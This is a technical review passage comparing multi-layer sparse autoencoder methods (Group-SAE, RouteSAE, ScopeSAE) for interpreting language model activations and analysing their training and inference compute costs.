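*Group-SAE* proposes sharing a dictionary only among layers with similar activations. Another option is to train one dictionary on many layers but give it only one layer's activation vector for each token. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* presents RouteSAE, which trains a small router to choose that layer. ScopeSAE, from Zeng and colleagues, chooses the layer that matters most for the model's prediction.

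### Grouping similar layers

The *Group-SAE* team compared layers by the angle between their activations for the same token. The distance between activations $x^i$ and $x^j$ is

$$d(x^i, x^j) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x^i\cdot x^j}{\lVert x^i\rVert\,\lVert x^j\rVert} .$$

Activations that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, perpendicular ones 0.5 and opposite ones 1. The team averaged this distance over 10 million tokens for every pair of layers. They chose angles because a latent's activation depends largely on the angle between its direction and the activation vector, so vectors that point in similar directions should activate similar latents.

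Every layer starts as its own group. An algorithm then repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the largest distance between any layer in one and any layer in the other. The team chose the smallest number of groups for which the distance between the two most dissimilar layers in each group, averaged over the groups, was below 0.2. This threshold corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, or a cosine similarity of about 0.81.

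| Model | Layers | Groups | Layers in each group (counted from zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 0–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–10, 11–12, 13–15, 16–18, 19–20, 21–22 |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 0–1, 2–4, 5–8, 9–10, 11–12, 13–14 |

The table leaves out each model's last layer, which needs its own SAE because its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern. Every group in the table consists of neighbouring layers, although the algorithm does not require this. The groups are small because the direction of the activations changes a lot with depth. With all the layers of a model in one group, the distance would be 0.45 to 0.48, which means that activations from the most dissimilar layers are almost perpendicular.

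The threshold is looser than it looks because a single-layer group has distance 0, which lowers the average. In Pythia-160M, the average is 0.179 over all groups but 0.215 over the five pairs alone.

Each group of layers gets one TopK SAE with 128 active latents and 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. For each token, the SAE trains on the vector from one randomly chosen layer in the group, whereas a multi-layer SAE would train on the vectors from all the layers. A group's SAE therefore trains on a billion vectors, as many as a single-layer SAE, but each layer in a group of four supplies only about a quarter of them.

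### What grouping saves and loses

Grouping reduced training compute by 42.5% on Pythia-160M, 53.3% on Pythia-410M and 53.7% on Pythia-1B, compared with training a full-size SAE for each layer. The fraction of variance unexplained rose by about 0.015 in each model, a relative increase of roughly 16% for Pythia-160M and 9% for Pythia-1B.

The team also tried two other ways to use the reduced budget. One used the same number of groups but made them nearly equal in size, without measuring any angles. The other kept a separate SAE for every layer but made each narrower. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy as a percentage of the model's own cross-entropy.

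| Measure | Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | Groups by angle | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU | Equal groups | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| FVU | Narrower SAE per layer | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Cross-entropy increase | Groups by angle | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
| Cross-entropy increase | Equal groups | 5.40% | 6.01% | 6.63% |
| Cross-entropy increase | Narrower SAE per layer | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

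Equal groups of layers reconstruct about as well as narrower SAEs but do 15% to 27% less harm to predictions. Clustering layers by angle lowers the reconstruction error slightly, but it has little consistent effect on predictions, and equal groups do better on Pythia-160M, so a researcher could skip the clustering and lose little.

The latents were about as easy to interpret as those of single-layer SAEs. Gemini 2.0 Flash described 64 random latents per SAE, then used the descriptions to predict which texts and tokens activate each latent. Its prediction scores differed only marginally between the two kinds of SAE.

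Most latents peak at one layer of their group and are also active at neighbouring ones. They spread more widely in early layers and in larger models. Latents that peak at the first or last layer of a group tend to be specific to that layer.

Grouping reduces duplication but doesn't remove it. If a feature for French persists from layer 5 to layer 12 of Pythia-410M, a per-layer suite needs eight latents for it, while the grouped dictionaries need three, for layers 5–6, 7–10 and 11–12. The team tested only Pythia models, with one activation function and one ratio of dictionary width to model dimension, so the best groups for other model families are unknown.

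### A router that learns to choose

RouteSAE shares one dictionary across a much wider range. The RouteSAE team tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, with layers 3 to 11 as candidates. For each token, the router adds up the activations $x_i$ from those nine layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, and turns the result into one probability per layer:

$$v = \sum_i x_i, \qquad \alpha = W_{\text{router}}\,v, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i p_i .$$

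It then takes the activation of the most probable layer, $i^*$, multiplies it by that layer's probability, and passes it to a TopK SAE:

$$x_{\text{route}} = p_{i^*}\,x_{i^*}, \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x_{\text{route}} - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_{\text{route}} - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Multiplying by $p_{i^*}$ makes the router trainable. Choosing a maximum gives no gradient, but the probability changes smoothly with the router's weights. A soft version, which feeds the SAE a weighted mixture of all nine layers, showed no clear benefit.

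The router adds only 18,432 weights to the roughly 67 million in the SAE's encoder and decoder. A crosscoder of the same width over the same nine layers would need about 600 million.

With 64 active latents, the team reports 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs and a 22.3% higher interpretability score. The main baseline is a TopK SAE at layer 11, about three quarters of the way through the model. To count interpretable features, they ran 10 million tokens through the model and kept only activations above 15. For each token that activated a latent, they kept the two strongest contexts, and they counted the latent if it had at least four contexts. A latent that responds to only one token has at most two contexts, so it is never counted, even if its meaning is clear.

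OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 100 of the counted latents on a scale of 1 to 5 for how consistently their contexts fit one pattern. RouteSAE scored above 4.4 at every sparsity level, while the TopK SAE's score fell from just over 4.0 with 48 active latents to about 3.7 with 72.

The crosscoder did badly in this comparison, with only about 200 interpretable features, but it is a weak baseline. The team had no official code for it and warned that their version may not show what crosscoders can do. They also suspect that a threshold of 15 is too high for it. In the later tests by Zeng and colleagues, only 8.8% of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents were ever active, but its latents scored 4.16 for interpretability, almost the same as the TopK SAE's 4.15. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would compare.

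### Does the loss reward a smaller input?

RouteSAE's loss has a flaw. If the SAE misses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the squared length of its input, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \varepsilon\, p_{i^*}^2\, \lVert x_{i^*} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The router can lower this loss by lowering $p_{i^*}$, without any improvement in the latents. With nine layers, this largest probability ranges from 1/9, when the router is undecided, to 1, when it is certain. Going from certain to almost undecided makes the loss about 81 times smaller. The SAE barely has to adapt, because the output of a TopK SAE without offsets shrinks in exact proportion to its input.

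As written, the loss therefore rewards the router for shrinking the input. The team normalised the activations before training, which should stop the router from preferring layers with short vectors, but normalisation doesn't affect $p_{i^*}$. Dividing the loss by the squared length of $x_{\text{route}}$ would remove the reward.

There is some evidence that the probabilities did not fall all the way to 1/9. If they had, the input would have shrunk ninefold and the latent activations would have been about nine times smaller, so few of them would have exceeded the fixed threshold of 15. But RouteSAE had more latents above the threshold than the TopK SAE did. This argument assumes that the team measured activations on the rescaled input, as the equations imply.

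### Did the router settle on one layer?

The RouteSAE team plotted the weight the router gave each layer during training and found a U shape, with the most weight on the shallowest and deepest candidate layers. They connect this to earlier work by Yun and colleagues, in which features tied to single words peaked in early layers and features for longer patterns grew stronger with depth.

Zeng and colleagues trained their own RouteSAE on the same model, with the same candidate layers and dictionary width, and found that the router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. They attribute this to the loss, which trains the router and the SAE together to minimise reconstruction error, so the router learns to pick whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct. In their tests, RouteSAE also lost most of its advantage over the TopK SAE. It had 4.5% fewer interpretable latents (2,784) and scored about 2% higher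 (4.25).

The two findings may be compatible, because the papers measure different things. Suppose that for every token the router gives layer 3 a probability of 0.14, layers 10 and 11 a probability of 0.13 each, and the six layers in between 0.10 each. The average weights then form a U, but layer 3 always has the highest weight. The router's loss would also be about 50 times smaller than that of a fully confident router, so both incentives in the loss could push it towards this state.

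The RouteSAE team's own examples don't rule out a collapse. They include latents from layers 4, 10 and 11 as well as layer 3, but even the collapsed router sent 0.24% of tokens to layer 10. That is about 24,000 of 10 million evaluation tokens, enough to produce a few latents.

Their reconstruction errors are weak evidence of a collapse. The normalised error was about 0.15 for the TopK SAE, 0.18 for RouteSAE and 0.25 for a baseline with random routing. If RouteSAE had spread its choices widely, we might expect an error closer to the random baseline's. But a router that is good at finding easily reconstructed vectors at many layers would also have a low error.

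The outcome may also differ between training runs, since the RouteSAE paper reports that the weights depend on the dictionary's width and the number of active latents. Counting the layers that the original trained router chose would settle what happened in those experiments.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a design that guards against this kind of collapse. A router sends each activation to one of many small SAEs, and training balances good reconstruction against use of all the SAEs. RouteSAE's loss has no term that encourages use of all the layers. Adding one would spread the choices over the layers, but it wouldn't make the router choose the right layer for each token.

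### Choosing the layer that matters for the prediction

ScopeSAE takes the choice away from the SAE's loss. Zeng and colleagues calculate how much each layer's activation contributes to the model's prediction of the next token. If $\mathcal{J}$ is the log-probability of that token and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the score is

$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell}\mathcal{J} \cdot h_\ell .$$

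The gradient $\nabla_{h_\ell}\mathcal{J}$ measures how the log-probability responds to small changes in the activation. Setting the activation to zero changes it by $-h_\ell$, so the log-probability would fall by $s_\ell$ if the response were linear. One backward pass gives the scores for all layers.

The layer with the highest score supplies the token's training vector. Before choosing, Zeng and colleagues subtract the token's average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that layers with larger gradients don't have an advantage. This can't have that effect, because shifting and scaling all of a token's scores by the same amounts doesn't change which one is highest.

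Zeng and colleagues then standardise the chosen vector to mean zero and variance one, and train a TopK SAE to reconstruct it. The loss divides the squared error by the squared length of the vector, so a small input does not by itself lower the loss. To test the SAE, they undo the standardisation and write the reconstruction back at the chosen layer, which can differ from token to token.

The choices were spread over all nine candidate layers, with 15.4% at layer 3, 17.8% at layer 11 and 8% to 12% at each of the others. With 64 active latents, the results on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were:

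| Measure | TopK SAE at layer 11 | RouteSAE | ScopeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable latents | 2,916 | 2,784 | 5,319 |
| Interpretability score (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.44 |
| Change in cross-entropy | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.20 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 109 | 83 | 495 |

The larger number of interpretable latents seems to come from using many layers. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE at each of the 16 layers, and none had more than 3,135 interpretable latents. When they replaced the gradient score with one that measures the damage from deleting a layer's whole activation, the method selected layer 3 for every token and the count fell to 3,353. With a third score, which measures the damage from deleting only what each layer adds, the choices stayed spread across layers and the count was 5,040. It is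 less clear whether the chosen layers have to matter for the prediction. Training a dictionary on randomly chosen layers would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Zeng and colleagues found more interpretable latents in larger models and concluded that larger models contain more structure for a dictionary to learn.

| Model | Length of a standardised vector | Latents | Interpretable latents | Change in cross-entropy |
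|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30 | 7,168 | 433 (6%) | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45 | 16,384 | 5,319 (32%) | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 28,672 | 13,229 (46%) | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32,768 | 14,022 (43%) | −0.12 |

Part of this growth probably comes from the threshold. A standardised vector is longer in a model with more dimensions, so an activation of 15 is half the vector's length in the smallest model but less than a quarter in the largest.

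### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

A cross-entropy change of −0.20 means the model predicts text better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its original activations. ScopeSAE's reconstructions raise the probability of the correct token by a geometric average of about 22%, while the TopK SAE's lower it by about 10%. But ScopeSAE has nearly twice the TopK SAE's reconstruction error and more than four times its KL divergence. The KL figures are probably totals over texts of 512 tokens, which would make them about 0.97 per token for ScopeSAE and 0.21 for the TopK SAE.

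Zeng and colleagues explain all three results by arguing that the SAE drops parts of the activation that don't help the prediction, which raises the reconstruction error. The model then gives more probability to the correct token, which moves its output away from the original and raises the KL divergence.

To test this, they split what the reconstruction misses into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back raised cross-entropy by 0.33, and adding the parallel part back lowered it by 0.11. So leaving out the perpendicular part does account for the improvement. But that part still matters to the model, since restoring it changes the predictions a lot. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and this one is large.

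A simpler explanation for the higher reconstruction error may be that activations from nine layers are harder to reconstruct than those from one. The RouteSAE team's random routing didn't take the prediction into account, yet its error was about 0.25, almost the same as ScopeSAE's 0.24. The two teams prepared their activations differently, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

ScopeSAE uses the real next token to choose the layer, so its improvement might depend on having that token. Zeng and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole procedure with the model's own most likely token as the target, and the improvement remained. Over three training runs, the change in cross-entropy averaged −0.206, compared with −0.197 for the original method, and the number of interpretable latents was about the same.

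In this control, cross-entropy fell by 0.469 on tokens where the model's top guess was right and rose by 0.167 where it was wrong. This suggests that the improvement comes from the reconstructions making the model more confident in what it already predicts, which lowers average cross-entropy if the model is right often enough.

ScopeSAE's choice of layer may contribute to this. The reconstruction typically stretches the part of the activation parallel to the gradient by 28%. To a first approximation, that adds $0.28\,s_\ell$ to the log-probability of the target token, and ScopeSAE picks the layer where $s_\ell$ is largest. The rule isn't enough by itself, since cross-entropy rose by 0.081 when Zeng and colleagues applied it to SAEs trained separately on each layer. Lowering the model's temperature, which sharpens its output directly, would be a useful comparison. If it lowered cross-entropy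 as much, the dictionary would add nothing beyond confidence.

They also trained the decoder further to match the original model's output. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the change in cross-entropy went from −0.20 to +0.07. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement depends on decoder directions that only their choice of layers can produce. But training a decoder to imitate the original model would remove any difference between the two, including an improvement with some other cause.

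Some of the figures also look odd together. The results for right and wrong guesses imply that the model's top guess was right on about 59% of tokens, but its original cross-entropy was reported as about 3.98, which is very high for a model that is right so often. If both figures come from the same evaluation, the model must have given the correct token a probability of roughly one in a thousand or less on the remaining 41%. This is worth checking before relying on the size of the effect.

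For interpretability, a negative change in cross-entropy isn't clearly an advantage, because an SAE is supposed to describe what the model computes, including its mistakes and uncertainty. By that standard, the TopK SAE and RouteSAE are more faithful than ScopeSAE, because their reconstructions change the output less.

ScopeSAE's latents may still be useful for steering. Zeng and colleagues looked for latents that were more active on helpful or on harmful responses, changed their activations, and had GPT-4o compare the new responses with the originals. Amplifying helpful latents won 62.5% of comparisons and suppressing them won 35.0%. Amplifying harmful latents won 35.7% and suppressing them won 62.9%. No other method had the expected pattern in all four cases, but each test used about 50 prompts, so the standard error is around 7 percentage points. Doubling the steering strength made many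 responses incoherent, and the win rates fell to between 2.5% and 18.6%.

### What a latent refers to

Each latent in a single-layer SAE describes activations at one layer, but a ScopeSAE latent can be active on vectors from different layers, so its meaning could shift between layers. To check this, Zeng and colleagues took 100 latents and recorded the layers chosen for the tokens that activated each one most strongly. For 87% of the latents, all of these tokens had the same layer, and for 95%, at least four fifths of them did. A latent for "act" and "acting" drew on layer 3 in all 43 cases, and one for "free", as in "free market", drew on layer 11 in all 64.

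Zeng and colleagues conclude that most latents refer to the activations of their own main layer. The latents do not all share one main layer, and training does not force a latent to stay with a single layer. In practice, ScopeSAE resembles a small suite of per-layer SAEs that divides 16,384 latents among nine layers, about 1,800 per layer on average. It can still learn separate latents for the same feature at layers 3 and 11.

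This may happen because the model encodes features in different directions at different layers, so that a latent fits only one of them. Or the selection rule may send similar tokens to the same layer. If it always chooses layer 3 for "act", the latent cannot activate at layer 11, even if the direction there is the same. Running the encoder on the activations that the rule did not choose would distinguish these two explanations.

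By contrast, many latents in multi-layer SAEs are active at different layers on different tokens. But Lawson and colleagues counted all activations, while Zeng and colleagues looked only at the strongest, and weaker activations may come from more layers.

The chosen layer also doesn't show where the model computes a concept. In ScopeSAE, about three quarters of the layer choices for latents that represent a concept across different words were layers 3 to 5. Latents for punctuation, numbers and word fragments drew on layers 9 to 11 more than on any other band. This is nearly the opposite of the usual view that early layers handle words and later ones handle meaning. RouteSAE found a latent for comparisons such as "more X than Y" in the deepest candidate layers, while a similar ScopeSAE latent drew on layer 3 in all 64 cases. Zeng and colleagues point out that their score measures how much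 a prediction depends on a layer's activation, not where the model represents a concept most strongly.

RouteSAE and ScopeSAE encode one layer per token, so they don't show whether a feature is present at the other eight layers. A grouped SAE can be run on every layer in its group, so it can track a latent across those layers on the same token, but a group usually contains only two to four layers.

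## What each strategy costs to train and run

Sharing a dictionary among similar layers roughly halved the compute needed to train dictionaries on the Pythia models, and ScopeSAE trains on only one vector per token. How much these savings matter depends on how much compute the other strategies need. That depends on the dimension $d$ of the residual stream, the number of layers $L$, the dictionary width $F$ and the number of training tokens $T$. The running example is a model with $d = 4{,}096$ and $L = 32$, the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, and dictionaries with $F = 131{,}072$ latents.

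### Weights and operations

An SAE's encoder and decoder have $Fd$ weights each, so it has $2Fd$ in total, or 1.07 billion in the example. Multiplying an activation by the encoder matrix takes $2Fd$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Without shortcuts, training does six computations of this size for every vector. It encodes the activation, decodes the latents, and calculates gradients for the latents, the decoder, the encoder and the offset that the encoder subtracts from its input. The total is

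$$6 \times 2Fd = 12Fd$$

operations per vector, the same formula as in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. In the example, this is 6.4 billion.

The formula agrees with real training runs. Gemma 2 9B has $d = 3{,}584$, so a batch of 4,096 vectors should take about 23 trillion operations at the same width. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch, which works out to about 510 trillion operations per second, or 52% of the advertised peak of their eight chips. They report 50.8%. At this speed, the example SAE would take about 3.5 hours to train on a billion tokens.

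A suite has a separate dictionary for each of the $L$ layers. A multi-layer SAE has only as many weights as a single-layer SAE, but it trains on $L$ vectors per token. A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each layer, so it takes as much training compute as $L$ separate SAEs of the same width. The training compute for any of these could instead go to one SAE at one layer with 32 times as many latents.

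| Strategy | Latents | Weights | Training operations per token | Activations to store for a billion tokens | Operations to encode one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE at one layer | 131,072 | $2Fd$ = 1.07 billion | $12Fd$ = 6.4 billion | 16 TB | 1.07 billion |
| One wide SAE at one layer | 4,194,304 | $2LFd$ = 34 billion | $12LFd$ = 206 billion | 16 TB | 34 billion |
| Per-layer suite | 4,194,304 | $2LFd$ = 34 billion | $12LFd$ = 206 billion | 524 TB | 1.07 billion at one layer, 34 billion at all |
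| Multi-layer SAE | 131,072 | $2Fd$ = 1.07 billion | $12LFd$ = 206 billion | 524 TB | 1.07 billion at one layer, 34 billion at all |
| Crosscoder over all layers | 131,072 | $2LFd$ = 34 billion | $12LFd$ = 206 billion | 524 TB | 34 billion |

At the Gemma Scope speed, 206 billion operations per token would take about four and a half days for a billion tokens.

The multi-layer SAE has only 1/32 as many latents as the suite, but Lawson and colleagues confirm that training it takes about as much compute as training a single-layer SAE for every layer on the same tokens. Sampling one layer per token, as in *Group-SAE*, could take far less compute. The *Group-SAE* team tried this with all of a model's layers except the last in one group. Of all their groupings, this one saved the most compute but gave the worst reconstructions and harmed the model's predictions the most.

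Strategies that use the same number of operations can need different hardware. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight, its gradient, and the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. The example SAE takes 17 GB and fits on one large GPU. The wide SAE and the crosscoder each take 550 GB, more than six 80 GB GPUs can hold. A suite has as many weights, but a team can train its SAEs one at a time on a single GPU, or all at once on separate machines that don't need to communicate. Gao and colleagues had to split their dictionary of 16 million latents into 512 parts, which had to exchange their largest values at every step to find the top $k$.

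### One forward pass produces every layer

A language model computes its layers in order, so one forward pass produces all the activations that a suite of single-layer SAEs, a multi-layer SAE or a crosscoder needs. That pass takes about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token for a model with 8 billion weights. A single SAE at the middle layer needs only the first half of the model, which takes about 8 billion operations per token.

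Generating the activations takes 8 billion operations, more than the 6.4 billion needed to train one SAE of the example size. For the suite, generating activations takes 16 billion of the 222 billion total. The suite therefore takes about 15 times as much compute as the single SAE, not 32 times. The totals in *Group-SAE* similarly imply that generating activations took roughly a tenth of the compute for a full Pythia suite.

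In the example, each extra layer adds 16 TB of storage per billion tokens, because a token's activation at one layer takes 16,384 bytes in 32-bit precision. The data also has to reach the chips fast enough. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to train a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B, and had several training runs share the same reads. Narrower SAEs finish each batch sooner, so they need data even faster. For their smallest SAEs, moving the data onto the chips could take longer than the training step itself. A suite of narrow dictionaries is therefore more likely to be limited by data loading than one wide dictionary.

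### Cost in use

Using a trained dictionary takes much less compute than training it, because there are no gradients to calculate. Encoding one token takes $2Fd$ operations, and decoding adds only $2kd$ for $k$ active latents, or about half a million when $k = 64$. In the example, running one SAE alongside the language model adds about 7% to the model's own compute. Running the whole suite adds 34 billion operations to the model's 16 billion, which brings the total to about three times the compute of the model alone.

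To monitor one layer, a researcher can run a suite or a multi-layer SAE on that layer's activations alone, but a global crosscoder needs the activations from every layer.

Interpreting the latents also takes work in proportion to their number, so the suite or the wide SAE requires 32 times as much as the multi-layer SAE or the crosscoder. Even automated descriptions can cost thousands of dollars, according to work by Paulo and colleagues that *Group-SAE* cites.

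### Skipping inactive latents

The formula $12Fd$ assumes that every computation involves every latent. In a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents, perhaps 64 are active on a given token, and the rest contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues wrote routines called sparse kernels that take advantage of this. The decoder adds up only the active latents' directions, and the gradients for the latents, the decoder and the encoder also involve only the active latents. The gradient for the input offset still needs the whole encoder matrix, but only once per batch, because Gao and colleagues add up the batch's gradients before multiplying by that matrix.

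The encoder's forward pass still has to compute all 131,072 values to find the largest. This is the only one of the six large computations left, so the kernels can reduce compute by at most a factor of six. For the example SAE, that is a reduction from 6.4 billion operations per token to 1.07 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass took much of the remaining compute, and that storing its output took much of the memory. A naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale. With the kernels, their countermeasure against dead latents adds only about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the encoder's output.

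The kernels reduce operations by the same factor of six for suites and global crosscoders, so the comparison between the two doesn't change. The comparison with a single SAE does change, because the language model's forward pass still takes the same number of operations. With ideal kernels, one SAE at the middle layer would take about 9 billion operations per token in total and the suite about 50 billion, or 5.5 times as many.

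Weakly causal crosscoders gain much more from kernels, because most of their weights are in the decoder. In the 18-layer model that Lindsey and colleagues used, a latent has on average 9.5 decoder vectors and only one encoder vector. Without kernels, the weakly causal version takes about the same compute as a global crosscoder, even though it needs three to four times as many latents. If decoding took no compute, it would need about a fifth as much compute as the global one. It would also need about 2.5 times less than separate SAEs, which needed about half as much as the global crosscoder at large budgets. This is an ideal case, but it makes Lindsey and colleagues' guess that kernels could put weakly causal crosscoders ahead look reasonable.

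Google had the same problem with its newer suite. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) notes that the input batch grows in proportion to the number of layers. If each layer also has its own latents and those latents write to every later layer, the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. With 131,072 latents per layer, the example would need 283 billion decoder weights. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google had to design specialised sparse kernels so that the resources needed would grow only linearly.

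### Cheaper encoders

Once the encoder's forward pass is the bottleneck, further savings have to come from reducing its compute. A Switch SAE's router sends each activation to only one of $N$ small SAEs, called experts, so the encoder computes $F/N$ values instead of $F$ and training takes about $12Fd/N$ operations per vector. With 32 experts, the wide SAE in the table would take 6.4 billion operations per token, the same as the narrow one. It would still have 34 billion weights, though each expert could be placed on its own GPU. Each expert would train on only about 1/32 of the vectors.

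*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* tested Switch SAEs on GPT-2 small, mostly at layer 8. They often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. At the same width they did worse, because several experts had to learn the same features. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch SAEs' decoder directions had a near-copy (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while ordinary TopK SAEs had practically none.

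The drop in quality depends on the site. The table compares SAEs of equal width with 64 active latents, and the Switch SAEs use eight experts. Replacing the activations with zeros increases cross-entropy, and "loss recovered", a lenient measure, is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids.

| Model, layer and site | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
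|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Switch SAEs therefore suit residual stream dictionaries, at one layer or at every layer. They would be a poor choice for the attention and MLP dictionaries in a suite like Gemma Scope. The experiments also didn't cover steering or circuit tracing, where near-copies of a feature in different experts could cause problems.

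A suite of single-layer SAEs is a kind of Switch SAE, with one expert per layer and a router that chooses the expert by layer number alone. It therefore has 32 times as many latents as a multi-layer SAE for the same compute.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces KronSAE, which divides the latents into groups of $m \times n$. For each group, the encoder computes only $m + n$ numbers, and each latent combines one of the $m$ with one of the $n$. With $m = 4$ and $n = 8$, the encoder does 12 multiplications by the activation vector instead of 32, about 2.7 times less compute. In most of the settings tested, KronSAE cut compute substantially with only a small change in the variance explained. However, latents in a group can't have independent encoder weights.

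### Starting from a neighbour's weights

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so an SAE trained on layer 10 should be a better starting point for layer 11 than random weights. *Group-SAE* describes earlier experiments in which Ghilardi and colleagues (2024) transferred SAEs between the layers of one model and found that this works for both later and earlier layers. Reconstruction worsened as the layers got further apart, in line with the angle between their activations.

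If each SAE after the first needed only a tenth of the usual training tokens, a 32-layer suite would need as many tokens as $1 + 31 \times 0.1 = 4.1$ full trainings, instead of 32. The fraction must depend on the model. In Pythia-70m, single-layer SAEs reconstruct even neighbouring layers badly, so a transferred SAE would need a lot of retraining. Neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models, so transfer should be easier.

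Transfer might also leave researchers with fewer latents to match between layers. Latent 512 at layer 11 would start as a copy of latent 512 at layer 10, and some latents might keep their meaning and number through training. But short training could leave latents close to their starting points, which would make features look more persistent than they are.

The same idea works between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted affine maps between the residual streams of a small and a large model and used them to transfer SAE weights. They found the two models' representations highly similar, and propose training SAEs on the small model and moving them to the large one to save compute.

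### Published training times

Published training times vary more than the formulas would suggest.

| Dictionary | Hardware time |
|---|---|
| SAE at layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, 64 times as wide as the residual stream | 116 GPU-hours (Nvidia A100) |
| SAE at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also 64 times as wide | 352 GPU-hours (A100) |
| Most of the multi-layer SAEs of Lawson and colleagues | 12 to 24 hours on one Nvidia RTX 3090 |
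| Their largest multi-layer SAEs | Up to three days on one A100 |
| Crosscoder over two training checkpoints of one model, 16,384 latents | About 6 hours on one A100 |
| The same over three checkpoints | About 12 hours on one A100 |

The Qwen figures come from *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026). The second model's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions instead of 2,048, so by the formula its SAE should need about 56% as much compute per token, but training it on the same texts took three times as many GPU-hours. The run used eight GPUs instead of four, and poor coordination between them could explain some of the difference. The crosscoder figures, from *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), show a smaller mismatch. Going from two checkpoints to three should raise compute by half, but it doubled the time. Operation counts are a good guide to how GPU time grows with width and layers, but an inefficient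 setup can easily add more GPU time than the difference between two strategies.

### What equal compute leaves open

The table gives the suite and the wide SAE the same training compute, but the wide SAE would need more, because wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues' measurements on GPT-4 imply that total compute grows as about $F^{1.65}$. With 32 times the compute of the example SAE, a fully trained SAE could have only $32^{1/1.65} \approx 8$ times as many latents, or about 1.1 million. Lieberum and colleagues only doubled the tokens for dictionaries eight times as wide, and on their schedule a million-latent SAE takes half as much compute as a 32-layer suite.

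One option is a wide SAE with 1.1 million latents at one layer, and another is a suite of SAEs with 131,072 latents at each of 32 layers. If coverage depends on frequency as Templeton and colleagues found, the wide SAE has latents for concepts about eight times rarer than those the suite covers. The total number of features each option learns depends on how many layers a feature lasts. The suite would learn 4.2 million distinct features if each lasted only one layer, four times as many as the wide SAE, but only 131,072 if each persisted through the whole model, an eighth as many. The totals are equal when the average feature lasts about four layers.

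Existing measurements fall on both sides of the break-even point. The rate at which latents disappeared in the study by Balcells and colleagues implies that they lasted two layers or fewer on average, which is probably too short to break even. The matched latents of Balagansky and colleagues kept much of their meaning for about five layers, and many crosscoder latents span most or all layers. The break-even point is also calculated as if every latent were a separate feature, but wide dictionaries often use several latents for one concept.

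We can't use reconstruction error to answer the question either, because making an SAE wider lowers the error whether or not its latents improve. Reconstruction error is also undefined for the wide SAE at the 31 layers it wasn't trained on.

The equal-compute comparisons by Lindsey and colleagues and in *Group-SAE* apply every method to all layers (or all but the last), so they don't test the choice between a wide SAE at one layer and a suite of SAEs across layers. A direct test would train both on the same model with the same compute, then take a list of concepts with known frequencies, as Templeton and colleagues did with chemical elements and cities. It would count how many of the concepts have a latent in the wide SAE and how many have one in at least one SAE of the suite. The list would have to include concepts that the model computes only in its later layers, because the suite should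 have its clearest advantage on the frequent ones.
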